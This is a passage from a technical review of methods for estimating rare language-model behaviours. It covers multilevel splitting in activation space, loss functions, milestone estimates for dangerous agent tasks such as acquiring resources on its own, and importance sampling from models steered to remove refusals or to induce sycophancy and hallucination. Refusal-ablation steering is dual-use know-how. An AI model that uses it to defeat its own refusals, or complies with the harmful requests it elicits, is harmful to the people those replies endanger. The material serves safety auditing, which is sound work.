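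With $N = 10{,}000$ and perfectly mixed copies, the six-level estimate has a relative standard error of about 7%. Naive sampling would need 185 million draws to match it. But every step of the random walk also requires running the model. At 1,000 steps per copy, the five rounds of moves between the six levels take 50 million runs, so naive sampling needs less than four times as many. The difference grows for rarer events. Estimating a probability of $10^{-12}$ with an error of 10% takes 12 levels and about 110 million runs, while naive sampling would need about 90 trillion.

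These savings depend on a score that rises gradually toward the event. Like the gradient-guided searches for prompts, the method fails if the score doesn't rise as samples get closer to the trigger. Most runs also give too low an estimate when most of the event's probability lies among samples whose neighbors score poorly, because the early levels discard nearly all of those neighbors and the walk rarely returns to them.

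### Image classifiers

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used multilevel splitting to estimate how often a small random change to an input makes a neural network fail. The first test was on a network that predicts whether two cars will collide. This network is small enough for exact methods to show which of 500 safety properties can fail, and 172 can. Splitting found a failure for all 172. Naive sampling with 10 billion draws per property found none for the eight that fail least often, and it took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

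Both methods returned zero for the 328 properties that cannot fail. Without a cutoff, splitting would never stop on these properties, because the levels would keep approaching zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore end the run and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

On image classifiers, the estimates agreed with naive sampling wherever failures were common enough for naive sampling to measure. Color photographs needed more random-walk steps per level than handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many input values. In theory, keeping half of the samples at each level gives a less noisy estimate than keeping a tenth, but in practice the larger shares introduced bias, so the experiments kept a tenth.

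### Splitting in activation space

The random walk for images changes pixel values by small amounts. Text has no equivalent, since replacing one token can change the model's response completely. Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to activations, which are continuous. They tested their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), on Wu and Hilton's small transformers and random prompts.

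GA-AMLS uses the activation just before the model's final normalization step, which rescales the activation before the model computes the logits. It whitens the activations, as QLD does. The score of a whitened activation $u$ is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens:

$$s(u) = z_t(u) - \max_{j \ne t} z_j(u)$$

If the target's logit is 9 and its strongest competitor's is 13.5, the score is −4.5. The model outputs the target when the score reaches zero.

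The run starts with 2,000 activations from real prompts. At each level it keeps roughly half of them, makes copies, and moves every copy 900 times. From then on the activations no longer come from prompts, so the random walk needs a formula for how likely each one is. This formula, the prior $\pi$, treats the 512 coordinates as independent and gives each the same Student-t distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails than a Gaussian. A move from $u$ proposes the point

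$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise. GA-AMLS rejects $u'$ if its score is below the current level, and otherwise applies the Metropolis-Hastings rule. It tunes $h$ early in each level so that the walk accepts about 57% of proposals.

The gradient comes from the prior, so it pulls activations back toward typical values regardless of the target token. Only the rising levels push them toward the target. The Student-t prior's thick tails make this possible by weakening the pull on extreme values. For a coordinate with value $u$, the pull is $6u/(5+u^2)$, which is 1 at $u = 1$ and only 0.57 at $u = 10$, where a Gaussian prior's pull would be 10. In tuning runs on more common tokens, Gaussian priors gave a median loss about five times that of matching Student-t priors. A random walk without the gradient had about twice the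 loss, even with twice as many steps.

### When the prior is wrong

GA-AMLS estimates how often the target would win if activations followed the prior. Even a perfect estimate of this frequency can be far from the frequency among real prompts. Suppose the target wins exactly when one coordinate exceeds 6. The Student-t prior gives this a probability of $9 \times 10^{-4}$. If the real coordinate is Gaussian, the true probability is $10^{-9}$, so the estimate is almost a million times too high.

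Treating the coordinates as independent can cause errors in the other direction. If the target needs two coordinates above 6, the prior gives a probability of $8.5 \times 10^{-7}$. But if the same unusual prompts push both coordinates to extremes, the true probability could be as high as $9 \times 10^{-4}$, about 1,100 times the estimate. QLD also assumes independence, but only between two parts of the activation, both taken from real prompts.

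Parulekar and Liu tried different priors on 12 target tokens for the hexadecimal prompts, using the two-layer model, and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The count rose as the prior's tails got thinner: none with three degrees of freedom, one with the usual five, six with ten, and 11 with a Gaussian. Giving all the coordinates a shared tail, so that they tend to be extreme together, also removed the usual prior's one failure, though one token in 12 is weak evidence. The choice of prior made little difference on Python tokens and English words.

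The walk seems to work well, since scores stop resembling their earlier values after roughly ten steps, far fewer than the 900 available. Five runs for the same token typically agreed to within about 25%. But the typical error across tokens ranged from fivefold to more than a thousandfold, depending on the model and prompt distribution, so a tester who repeated an estimate and got similar results might wrongly conclude that it was accurate.

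GA-AMLS also takes a lot of computation. On the two-layer model it needed a median of 408 seconds per token, compared with 1.3 for QLD. One estimate takes as much computation as running that model on about 8 million random prompts, based on the operation counts that Parulekar and Liu report. Naive sampling could use the same prompts for all 256 target tokens, but GA-AMLS starts over for each, so covering all 256 would take about half the computation of the brute-force sampling that produced the ground truth. The comparison should favor GA-AMLS more in a large model, because scoring an activation involves only the last step of the model's computation, however many layers come before it.

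### Choosing a loss function

Comparing estimators requires a loss function, which turns a true probability and an estimate into a penalty. Squared error is unsuitable here. An estimate of zero for a true probability of $10^{-9}$ has a squared error of $10^{-18}$. An estimate that is 10% too high for a probability of $10^{-5}$ has a squared error of $10^{-12}$, a million times as much, although it is nearly right. An average over many tokens would therefore almost entirely measure accuracy on the most common ones.

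Comparing logarithms works for probabilities of very different sizes, but it rewards an estimate that is too low when the tester is unsure. Suppose a probability is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The expected number of occurrences in deployment depends on the average, about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The estimate that minimizes the expected squared error in the logarithm is $10^{-7}$, which is 50 times lower. A loss function is called proper if reporting the average always gives the lowest expected loss.

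Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss, $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ is the estimate. This loss is proper, meaning that when $p$ is uncertain, estimating its mean minimizes the expected loss. The part of the expected loss that depends on $q$ is $\mathbb{E}[p]/q + \ln q$, and its derivative is zero when $q = \mathbb{E}[p]$. But $p/q$ grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so a method that returns zero for one token has an infinite average loss even if it is exactly right on 255 others.

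Wu and Hilton's fitted correction replaces the zeros with a small positive number. Choosing that number well requires knowing the true probabilities for some cases, because a run that finds no triggers is compatible with both $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-12}$. The fit also hides consistent bias. If a method's estimates were always 100 times too high, the fit would divide them all by 100, and the method would score as well as a perfect one.

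Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero, so it can score the raw estimates. In the notation used above, their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

$$B(p, q) = p^{\alpha-2} \int_p^q (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The integral adds up a penalty from the true probability to the estimate. The factor $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$ makes the penalty grow faster at small values of $t$, where underestimates lie. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when $q = 0$, and $p^{\alpha-2}$ gives the same relative error about the same penalty for rare and common tokens. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula reduces to the Itakura-Saito loss.

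The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much worse an underestimate is than an equally large overestimate. Substituting $t = pu$ and ignoring $\varepsilon$, the losses for a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate are

$$\int_1^{10} (u-1)\,u^{-\alpha}\,du \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_{0.1}^{1} (1-u)\,u^{-\alpha}\,du$$

At $\alpha = 1.5$, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate both have a loss of 2.96. At $\alpha = 2$, the overestimate has a loss of $\ln 10 + 0.1 - 1 = 1.40$ and the underestimate has a loss of $10 - \ln 10 - 1 = 6.70$, nearly five times as large. At $\alpha = 3$, the underestimate's loss is 100 times the overestimate's. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods neutrally and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

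| Estimate | Loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ | Loss at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| Zero, when the truth is $10^{-7}$ | 334 | 303,000 |

The last row uses the values of $\varepsilon$ from their experiments. The penalty for estimating zero depends strongly on the true probability, unlike the other penalties. At $\alpha = 1.5$, it is about 30 for a token with probability $10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 for one with probability $10^{-5}$.

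### Why the ranking reverses

The table gives each method's average loss over the eight prompt distributions.

| Method | 1 layer, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2 layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 4 layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 1 layer, $\alpha = 2$ | 2 layers, $\alpha = 2$ | 4 layers, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,020 | 860 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
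| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD on 20 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt distribution at $\alpha = 1.5$, but QLD has the lower loss on all 24 at $\alpha = 2$. Each method's estimates are the same at both values of $\alpha$. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, which adds little to the loss at $\alpha = 2$. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates.

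A few tokens can determine how methods rank. Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, while another's are exactly right on 99% of tokens but 1,000 times too low on the rest. The first method has the higher average loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ (2.96 against 0.59) but the lower one at $\alpha = 2$ (1.40 against 9.92).

Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on which errors do more harm, and that QLD's bias can serve as a hedge in a cautious audit. But a tester could add a safety margin to any method's estimates. In the example above, multiplying the second method's estimates by ten lowers its loss at $\alpha = 2$ from 9.92 to 2.33. QLD can also still underestimate despite its bias. Most of its loss on the two-layer model at $\alpha = 2$ comes from the hexadecimal prompts, where the loss averages 14,600, which only severe underestimates can produce.

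Hexadecimal prompts also account for the near tie between GA-AMLS and QLD on the two-layer model at $\alpha = 1.5$. Without them, the averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. GA-AMLS leads most clearly on rare tokens. For tokens with probabilities between about $10^{-8}$ and $5 \times 10^{-8}$, QLD's loss is 2.4 to 4.5 times GA-AMLS's, depending on the model. For tokens with probabilities above about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, QLD has the lower loss on the two- and four-layer models.

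The importance sampling methods come last under both settings, mostly because of their uncorrected zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the published QLD code, which made QLD more accurate. The four methods used different amounts of compute, with GA-AMLS using roughly 40 times as much arithmetic per token as MHIS.

### Milestones in agent tasks

Evaluators also multiply conditional success rates to estimate how likely an AI agent is to complete a long, dangerous task, such as acquiring resources on its own. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024. Evaluators divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They set up the situation at the start of each milestone, run the agent from there a few times, and record how often it succeeds. If it passes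 three milestones 20%, 10% and 5% of the time, its estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product of those rates, or 1 in 1,000.

Multilevel splitting starts each stage from samples that passed the previous one, whereas the milestone method starts from a situation that the evaluators prepared, which may differ from any the agent would have reached on its own. An agent that barely passed the first milestone may have left errors that make the second one harder, in which case the product of the milestone probabilities is too high. The product can also be too low. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden factor, fixed at the start of each campaign of attempts, decides whether every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If the factor is favorable 1% of the time, the agent passes each of two milestones in 1% of separate tests, so the product is 1 in 10,000,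 but the true probability of passing both is 1 in 100.

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method later in 2024 and found that it can underestimate an agent's success rate, according to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. A more recent test on mathematics problems suggests that milestone results can also overstate success. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a "composition gap" between solving a problem's separate milestones and solving the whole problem. A model passes the milestone test if it solves each milestone at least once in eight attempts. The test leaves out the milestone that combines the earlier results, so part of the gap could come from that last step.

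The prepared situations are most reliable when a task has only one correct path. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a disk puzzle in which the instructions fix the strategy, so the correct situation before every step is known in advance. Testing a random subset of steps is then enough to estimate the success rate per step before running the whole task. But small errors in the estimate matter over a million steps. If steps fail independently, a failure rate of one in a million gives a 37% chance of finishing without a failure, and two in a million gives 14%.

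The chance of completing a task also depends on how many attempts the agent makes and how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider four milestones with ten failed runs at each and no successes. At 97.5% confidence, this record is compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, or about 6 in 100,000 for passing all four in a row. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record bounds the chance of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is ten attempts. Both limits assume that, whatever happened earlier, the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than from the prepared situation used in testing. The ten failed runs at each milestone do not test this assumption.

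## Importance sampling over outputs with an altered model

A model that refuses a request thousands of times may still comply once. Angell and colleagues estimate how often this happens for a single fixed prompt, so all the randomness is in the output. They use importance sampling, and their proposal distribution is a copy of the model altered to show the target behavior often.

### Drawing from the altered model

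The alteration is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights. The difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing. While the altered model writes, the program removes part of each activation's component along this direction. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much it removes, and the model complies more often as $\lambda$ rises.

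For a request $x$, the tester draws $N$ outputs from the altered model, and the judge marks those that show the behavior. The usual importance sampling formula, with the original model as $p$ and the altered one as $q$, then gives the estimate:

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(y_i)\,w(y_i), \qquad w(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose a marked output has a log probability of −310 under the original model and −298 under the altered one. Its weight is $e^{-12}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-6}$. If 1,000 draws produce 240 marked outputs with a total weight of 0.05, the estimated elicitation probability is $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

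### Why the weights of long outputs vary so much

The weight is a product of one factor per token, so small differences between the models compound. The logarithm of the weight is a sum, and if its terms are independent, its standard deviation grows with the square root of the output's length.

Suppose the altered model shows the behavior in 10% of its outputs, and among these hits the log ratio for each token has a standard deviation of 0.1. The log weights of long outputs are then roughly Gaussian. The middle column of the table compares a weight one standard deviation above the median with a weight one standard deviation below it.

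| Tokens in the output | High weight divided by low weight | Draws needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.7 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 2,600 |
| 400 | 55 | 54,000 |
| 900 | 403 | 8.1 million |

At 900 tokens, half of the behavior's probability under the original model comes from outputs with more than 90 times the average weight of a hit. The altered model produces such an output about once in 740 hits. A run of 1,000 draws has about 100 hits, so 87% of runs contain none of these outputs. The estimates from those runs are usually less than half the true value.

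The last column of the table comes from the variance, which can overstate the number of draws needed because extremely rare, enormous weights dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derived a different requirement from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let $p_A$ be the original model's distribution restricted to outputs that show the behavior. The divergence of the proposal from it is

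$$D(p_A \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_A}\!\left[\ln \frac{p_A(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

and the number of draws needed is roughly $e^{D(p_A \| q)}$. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an identity that splits this number into two factors:

$$e^{D(p_A \| q)} = \frac{1}{Q}\; e^{D(p_A \| q_A)}$$

Here $Q$ is the probability that the altered model shows the behavior, and $q_A$ is the altered model's distribution restricted to outputs that show it. The first factor is the average number of draws per hit. The second measures how much the two models' distributions over those outputs differ. With naive sampling the second factor is 1, so the required number of draws is one over the behavior's probability. Stronger steering usually makes the first factor smaller and the second larger.

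In the 900-token example, the factors are 10 and 90, so the estimate needs about 900 draws. This threshold is rough because its margin of error grows with the spread of the weights, and here one standard deviation of the log weight corresponds to a factor of 20. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for the estimate to converge. If the proposal drew a typical instance of the behavior as the original model would produce it, the amount that one output added to the estimate must become negligible compared with the true probability. With 1,000 draws in the example, one such output would add about 90% of the true probability, so 1,000 draws are far too few.

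### Bringing the two models closer together

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that a tester can meet such a requirement by drawing more outputs or by reducing the distance between the distributions. Angell and colleagues reduce the distance in two ways, then search for the best settings.

In the first, called mixing, the program draws each token from a blend of the two models:

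$$q_{\text{mix}}(y_t) = (1-\alpha)\,q(y_t) + \alpha\,p(y_t)$$

Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the steered model gives it only 0.0002. Drawing that token from the steered model multiplies the importance weight by 1,000. If we instead sample from a blend that gives the original model a share of $\alpha = 0.1$, the token's probability is 0.0202 and the factor falls to 9.9. The factor is never more than $1/\alpha$, because the blended probability is always at least $\alpha$ times the original.

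However, this limit applies to only one token. For 100 tokens the limit is $10^{100}$, which is too large to be useful. The tester could instead choose the original or the steered model at random before each output and use it for the whole text. If the tester chose the original with probability $\alpha$ and computed the weights from the combined distribution, no output's weight could exceed $1/\alpha$. But only the outputs from the steered model would show the behavior often.

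The second way is to sample the first $t$ tokens from the altered model and the rest from the original. After the switch, both probabilities come from the same model, so every later factor is exactly 1. If the proposal in the 900-token example switched at token 25 and still produced the behavior 10% of the time, the draws needed for a 10% error would fall from 8.1 million to about 1,200.

This works best if the beginning of a reply largely determines whether the model complies. If the original model goes back to refusing after the switch, hits become less common and the tester needs more draws.

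The steering strength $\lambda$, the mixing share $\alpha$ and the switching point $t$ can be combined in many ways. To choose among them, Angell and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal with the smallest $D(p_A \,\|\, q)$. This is the same divergence that determines the number of draws. They cannot sample from $p_A$ directly, so they draw outputs using randomly chosen settings, weight the hits, and score every candidate setting $\phi$ on them:

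$$\hat L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w(y_i)\,C(y_i)\,\ln q_\phi(y_i \mid x)$$

The procedure selects the setting with the lowest score. Suppose the trial draws contain two hits, with weights of 0.02 and 0.001. Setting A gives them log probabilities of −40 and −30, and setting B gives them −42 and −20. Before dividing by $N$, the scores are 0.83 for A and 0.86 for B. A is chosen even though B makes the second hit about 22,000 times as likely, because A makes the first hit more likely, and that hit represents 20 times as much probability under the original model.

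Scoring a setting only requires running the existing texts through the models, with no new samples from that setting. In the experiment on harmful requests, Angell and colleagues scored settings on a tenth of the requests, then applied one setting to all of them. Using a single setting saves work, but it may suit some requests poorly.

On every target model, the chosen steering strength had the lowest mean squared error of those compared. This result provides little information about rare behavior, because mean squared error depends mostly on the requests that often produce harmful replies.

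### Results on harmful requests and ordinary questions

The main experiment used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and the five models that gave far more harmful replies over 10,000 draws than under greedy decoding. For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an importance sampling estimate from 1,000 draws with a reference value from 10,000 naive draws. Most estimates were close to the reference values, and importance sampling approached those values in fewer draws than naive sampling did.

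They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer draws than brute-force sampling, and estimating probabilities near $10^{-4}$ from 500 draws. With 500 draws, brute-force sampling would produce no hits for about 95% of requests with that probability.

A second experiment estimated rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). It used 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait, including one about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal from an internet hoax. The program added a vector to the activations to encourage the behavior, whereas in the first experiment it removed a component to prevent refusals. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each reply for the trait and for coherence, and both scores had to reach 50 out of 100.

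On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. Angell and colleagues chose questions likely to bring out the traits because they needed reference values from brute-force sampling, so the results do not show how well the method works on typical questions.

The savings are in draws, not computation. Mixing requires running both models for each token, and choosing the settings takes additional draws. However, the reported 20-fold saving may understate the benefit for rare behavior, because it compares 500 draws with 10,000, and 10,000 plain draws estimate a probability of $10^{-4}$ very poorly.

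### What the reference values can check

A request with a probability of $10^{-4}$ produces an average of one hit in 10,000 draws. If it produces exactly one, the 95% confidence interval runs from $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$, a 220-fold range. Even at $10^{-3}$, with ten hits, the interval runs from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$. An importance sampling estimate could therefore easily be more accurate than the reference value used to judge it.

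Angell and colleagues left out every request whose reference value was zero. Judging by the share of requests with at least one hit, this would remove about 230 of the 313 requests for Phi-4 and about 260 for Olmo-3-7B. It also biases the remaining reference values upward. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ has a 9.5% chance of producing a hit and staying in the comparison. If it stays, its reference value is at least $10^{-4}$, so a perfect estimate would look at least ten times too low.

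The omitted requests could have helped detect overestimates. If importance sampling gave $10^{-3}$ for a request with no hits in 10,000 plain draws, the estimate would almost certainly be too high, because a request with that probability would produce no hits in fewer than one in 20,000 sets of 10,000 draws.

Angell and colleagues also raised all estimates below $10^{-6}$ to that value before comparing them. This floor hides how far off severe underestimates are. Against a reference of $10^{-4}$, for example, estimates of zero and $10^{-10}$ both count as 100 times too low. The measured advantage over naive sampling depends partly on the floor, because small naive samples often return zero.

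Some of the published estimates are much lower than any the experiment could check. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama-3.1-8B, $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4, and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. At Phi-4's estimated rate, naive sampling would produce one hit per 200 billion draws on average. The comparisons between original requests and paraphrases also start from estimates like these.

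A very low estimate still gives a lower limit on the true probability. Importance sampling estimates are never negative and average to the true value over many runs, so at most one run in ten can give an estimate more than ten times too high. If the judge made no mistakes, an estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ means, with 90% confidence, that the true probability is at least $5 \times 10^{-13}$. No similar argument gives an upper limit. Without further assumptions, the upper limit has to come from plain draws, and 10,000 draws without a hit rule out only probabilities above about 3 in 10,000.

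### Forms of the behavior that the altered model rarely shows

An estimate can be too low because the altered model favors one form of the behavior over another. Suppose the original model gives harmful help with probability $10^{-5}$. It complies immediately with probability $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and it refuses at first but then gives the information with probability $8 \times 10^{-6}$. Steering the model away from refusal makes immediate compliance common, say 30% of outputs, but it could also make initial refusals so rare that the second form appears only once in 100,000 draws.

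A run of 1,000 draws then has a 99% chance of missing the second form. It produces about 300 hits, and if their weights are equal, the tester reports a probability of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ with a standard error of 5%, although the true probability is five times as high.

Even with mixing, 1,000 draws may miss an important form. The cross-entropy method doesn't solve this problem, because it scores each setting using only the hits already found. If none of the trial settings produced that form, making it more likely doesn't improve a setting's score.

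Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small error estimated from the draws themselves cannot establish that importance sampling has converged. For any error tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated error will probably fall within that tolerance, however far the sampling distribution is from the target. The sample size in the proof is astronomically large, but they show with coin flips that the problem also occurs in practice.

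In their example, the proposal is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is the target's total probability, which is 1. There is a 41% chance that none of 1,000 draws has more than 65 heads. When this happens, the estimate is about 0.16 on average, with a standard error of about 0.06, and the calculation gives no sign that most of the probability is missing.

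They propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over repeated runs, and accepting the estimate only if this average is small, perhaps below 1%. In the coin example, a single draw of 65 heads would make up about a third of the total, so the check would catch the failure. But they also construct a case where the estimate passes the check and is still wrong, because half of the target's probability lies on one result that the proposal almost never draws. The example with two forms of harmful help is similar. Each of the 300 hits has about 0.3% of the total weight, so the estimate passes.

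Several proposals built in different ways would be less likely to all miss the same form. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to make an unsafe model. If the estimates differ by more than their errors allow, at least one is wrong, though they could also agree because all the proposals miss the same form.

### Judge errors at low rates

The estimate also depends on the judge, which for the harmful requests was a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the social media company Pinterest handles the same problem when a language model labels posts. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $r$ the share of real cases the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags,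 the measured rate is

$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

If the true rate of a behavior is $10^{-5}$, a million outputs would contain ten real cases. A judge that catches 90% of real cases and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag nine of them, along with about 1,000 harmless outputs. The measured rate would be 0.1009%, about 100 times the true rate, and fewer than one in 100 flagged outputs would be a real case.

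Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives a standard correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$\theta = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

With the exact error rates, the corrected rate is $10^{-5}$. But if the tester believes $f$ is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected rate is $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, 12 times too high. If the tester believes $f$ is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring $f$ closely enough to keep the error in the corrected rate to 10% would take about a billion outputs known to be harmless.

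Importance sampling leaves this bias in the average estimate but concentrates it in some of the runs. Suppose the altered model shows the behavior in 10% of its outputs and these hits all have equal weight, so each has a weight of $10^{-4}$. The other 90% of outputs are mostly refusals, and their weights are near 1.1 because the original model refuses slightly more often. In 41% of runs of 1,000 draws, the judge flags none of the roughly 900 harmless outputs, and the estimate is unaffected. In the other 59%, it flags at least one, and a single mistake adds about $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ to the estimate, making it more than 100 times too high.

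A tester can find such mistakes by reading the flagged outputs with the largest weights, since a wrongly flagged refusal weighs about 11,000 times as much as a real hit. For the same reason, Dobi and colleagues send human experts the flagged posts that most influence a suspicious result. Borderline outputs are harder to deal with because they may weigh about as much as real hits.

The StrongREJECT judge seems to make fewer false positives than the judge in this example. Its results for Olmo-3-7B imply a false positive rate of at most about 2 in 100,000 if mistakes are spread evenly across requests. That limit is still twice the true rate in the example and four million times Phi-4's estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$. Estimates can be this low because 1,000 draws usually contain no false positive when mistakes are this rare.

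The judge can also miss real cases, and its average miss rate can be misleading. Suppose it catches every blatant reply and no subtle ones. If the subtle replies make up 5% of the altered model's hits but have 80% of the total weight, the judge catches 95% of the hits and the estimate is 80% too low. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure the judge's error rates on items drawn and weighted in the same way as the main sample.

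When a judge flags nothing, the measured rate of zero puts no upper bound on the true rate without independent data, such as human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reached this conclusion in a study of a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect in an automated transaction service. Comparing the weighted estimates with 10,000 plain draws cannot reveal either kind of error, because the same judge labeled both sets of outputs.

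### Access to the model and longer outputs

Importance sampling in general needs only the token probabilities, but steering requires the model's weights, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest looking for proposal distributions that need less access, such as the ability to write the beginning of a reply and read the token probabilities.

The method can also be applied to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Even if the judge evaluates only the answer, the weight has to include the reasoning, since the altered model generated both. Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the weights could vary enormously without an early switch to the original model. In conversations with several turns, the weight is the product of the probability ratios for all of the model's replies. If the same simulated user talks to both models, the probabilities of the user's messages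 cancel.

### Rounding errors in token probabilities

The importance weights are also correct only if the tester knows the exact probabilities used to draw each token. Models usually generate text in a fast program, but the tester may compute the probabilities afterward in a different one. The two programs can give different probabilities even with identical model parameters, because computers round after each operation and the programs may add the same numbers in a different order.

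Researchers have documented this problem in reinforcement learning, where developers often generate text with one program and train the model with another. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces it largely to BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so rounding a logit of about 20 can change it by up to 0.0625.

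The effect is largest for unlikely tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, show that if no logit is off by more than a small amount $\epsilon$, the error in a token's log probability is at most about

$$2\epsilon\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\epsilon = 0.0625$, the limit is about 0.1% for a token with a probability of 99% and about 13% for a very rare one. The errors are also not neutral for the tokens that the program actually draws. A rare token is more likely to be drawn if rounding happened to raise its probability, so the fast program tends to give sampled rare tokens a higher probability than a precise program would.

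If a tester draws outputs with the fast program but computes the altered model's probabilities with a precise one, outputs with many rare tokens will tend to get weights that are too large, because the denominators are too small. The errors compound over the length of the output. With 400 uncertain tokens and independent errors of 5% each, a typical weight would be too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7. Errors in different outputs partly cancel unless one or two outputs dominate the estimate.

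Rounding can cause much larger errors in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token, because a tiny difference may change which components the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that disagreements between the training program and the one that generated the text were small for a conventional model but occasionally extreme for a mixture-of-experts model. Their averages imply that at least one token was more than 140 times as likely in the training program as in the other. A single token like that could dominate a risk estimate. The five models in the experiment on harmful requests are all conventional, so rounding probably affected those results much less.

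The tester can avoid part of the problem by recording the altered model's probabilities during sampling. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that importance sampling in training also requires this record. The original model's probabilities should come from the program the service uses, at the same precision, because that program determines what users receive. Qi and colleagues greatly reduced the disagreement by switching to FP16, which has eight times finer spacing than BF16. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports identical probabilities from two programs after making them carry out the calculations in the same way.

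Developers also cap extreme weights during training, which adds some bias but reduces variation. Capping is riskier when estimating the probability of rare behavior, because a few outputs with large weights may account for most of that probability. In the 900-token example, capping every weight at ten times the average weight of a hit would make the estimate about 65% too low on average.

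## Estimating through a series of intermediate distributions

Reweighting works poorly when the original model and the proposal differ greatly, because a few outputs then receive most of the total weight. A tester can instead place a series of distributions between the two and compare each one only with its neighbors.

Suppose that a score $\phi$ of a model's outputs has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a tester wants the probability of a score of 6 or more, which is about $10^{-9}$. Multiplying each output's probability by $e^{6\phi}$ and rescaling moves the mean to 6, so half of all draws score 6 or more. But the importance weights then include the rescaling constant, which is the average of $e^{6\phi}$ over the original model's outputs. Nearly all of that average comes from outputs with scores near 6, so estimating it to within 10% would take about $4 \times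 10^{17}$ draws from the original model.

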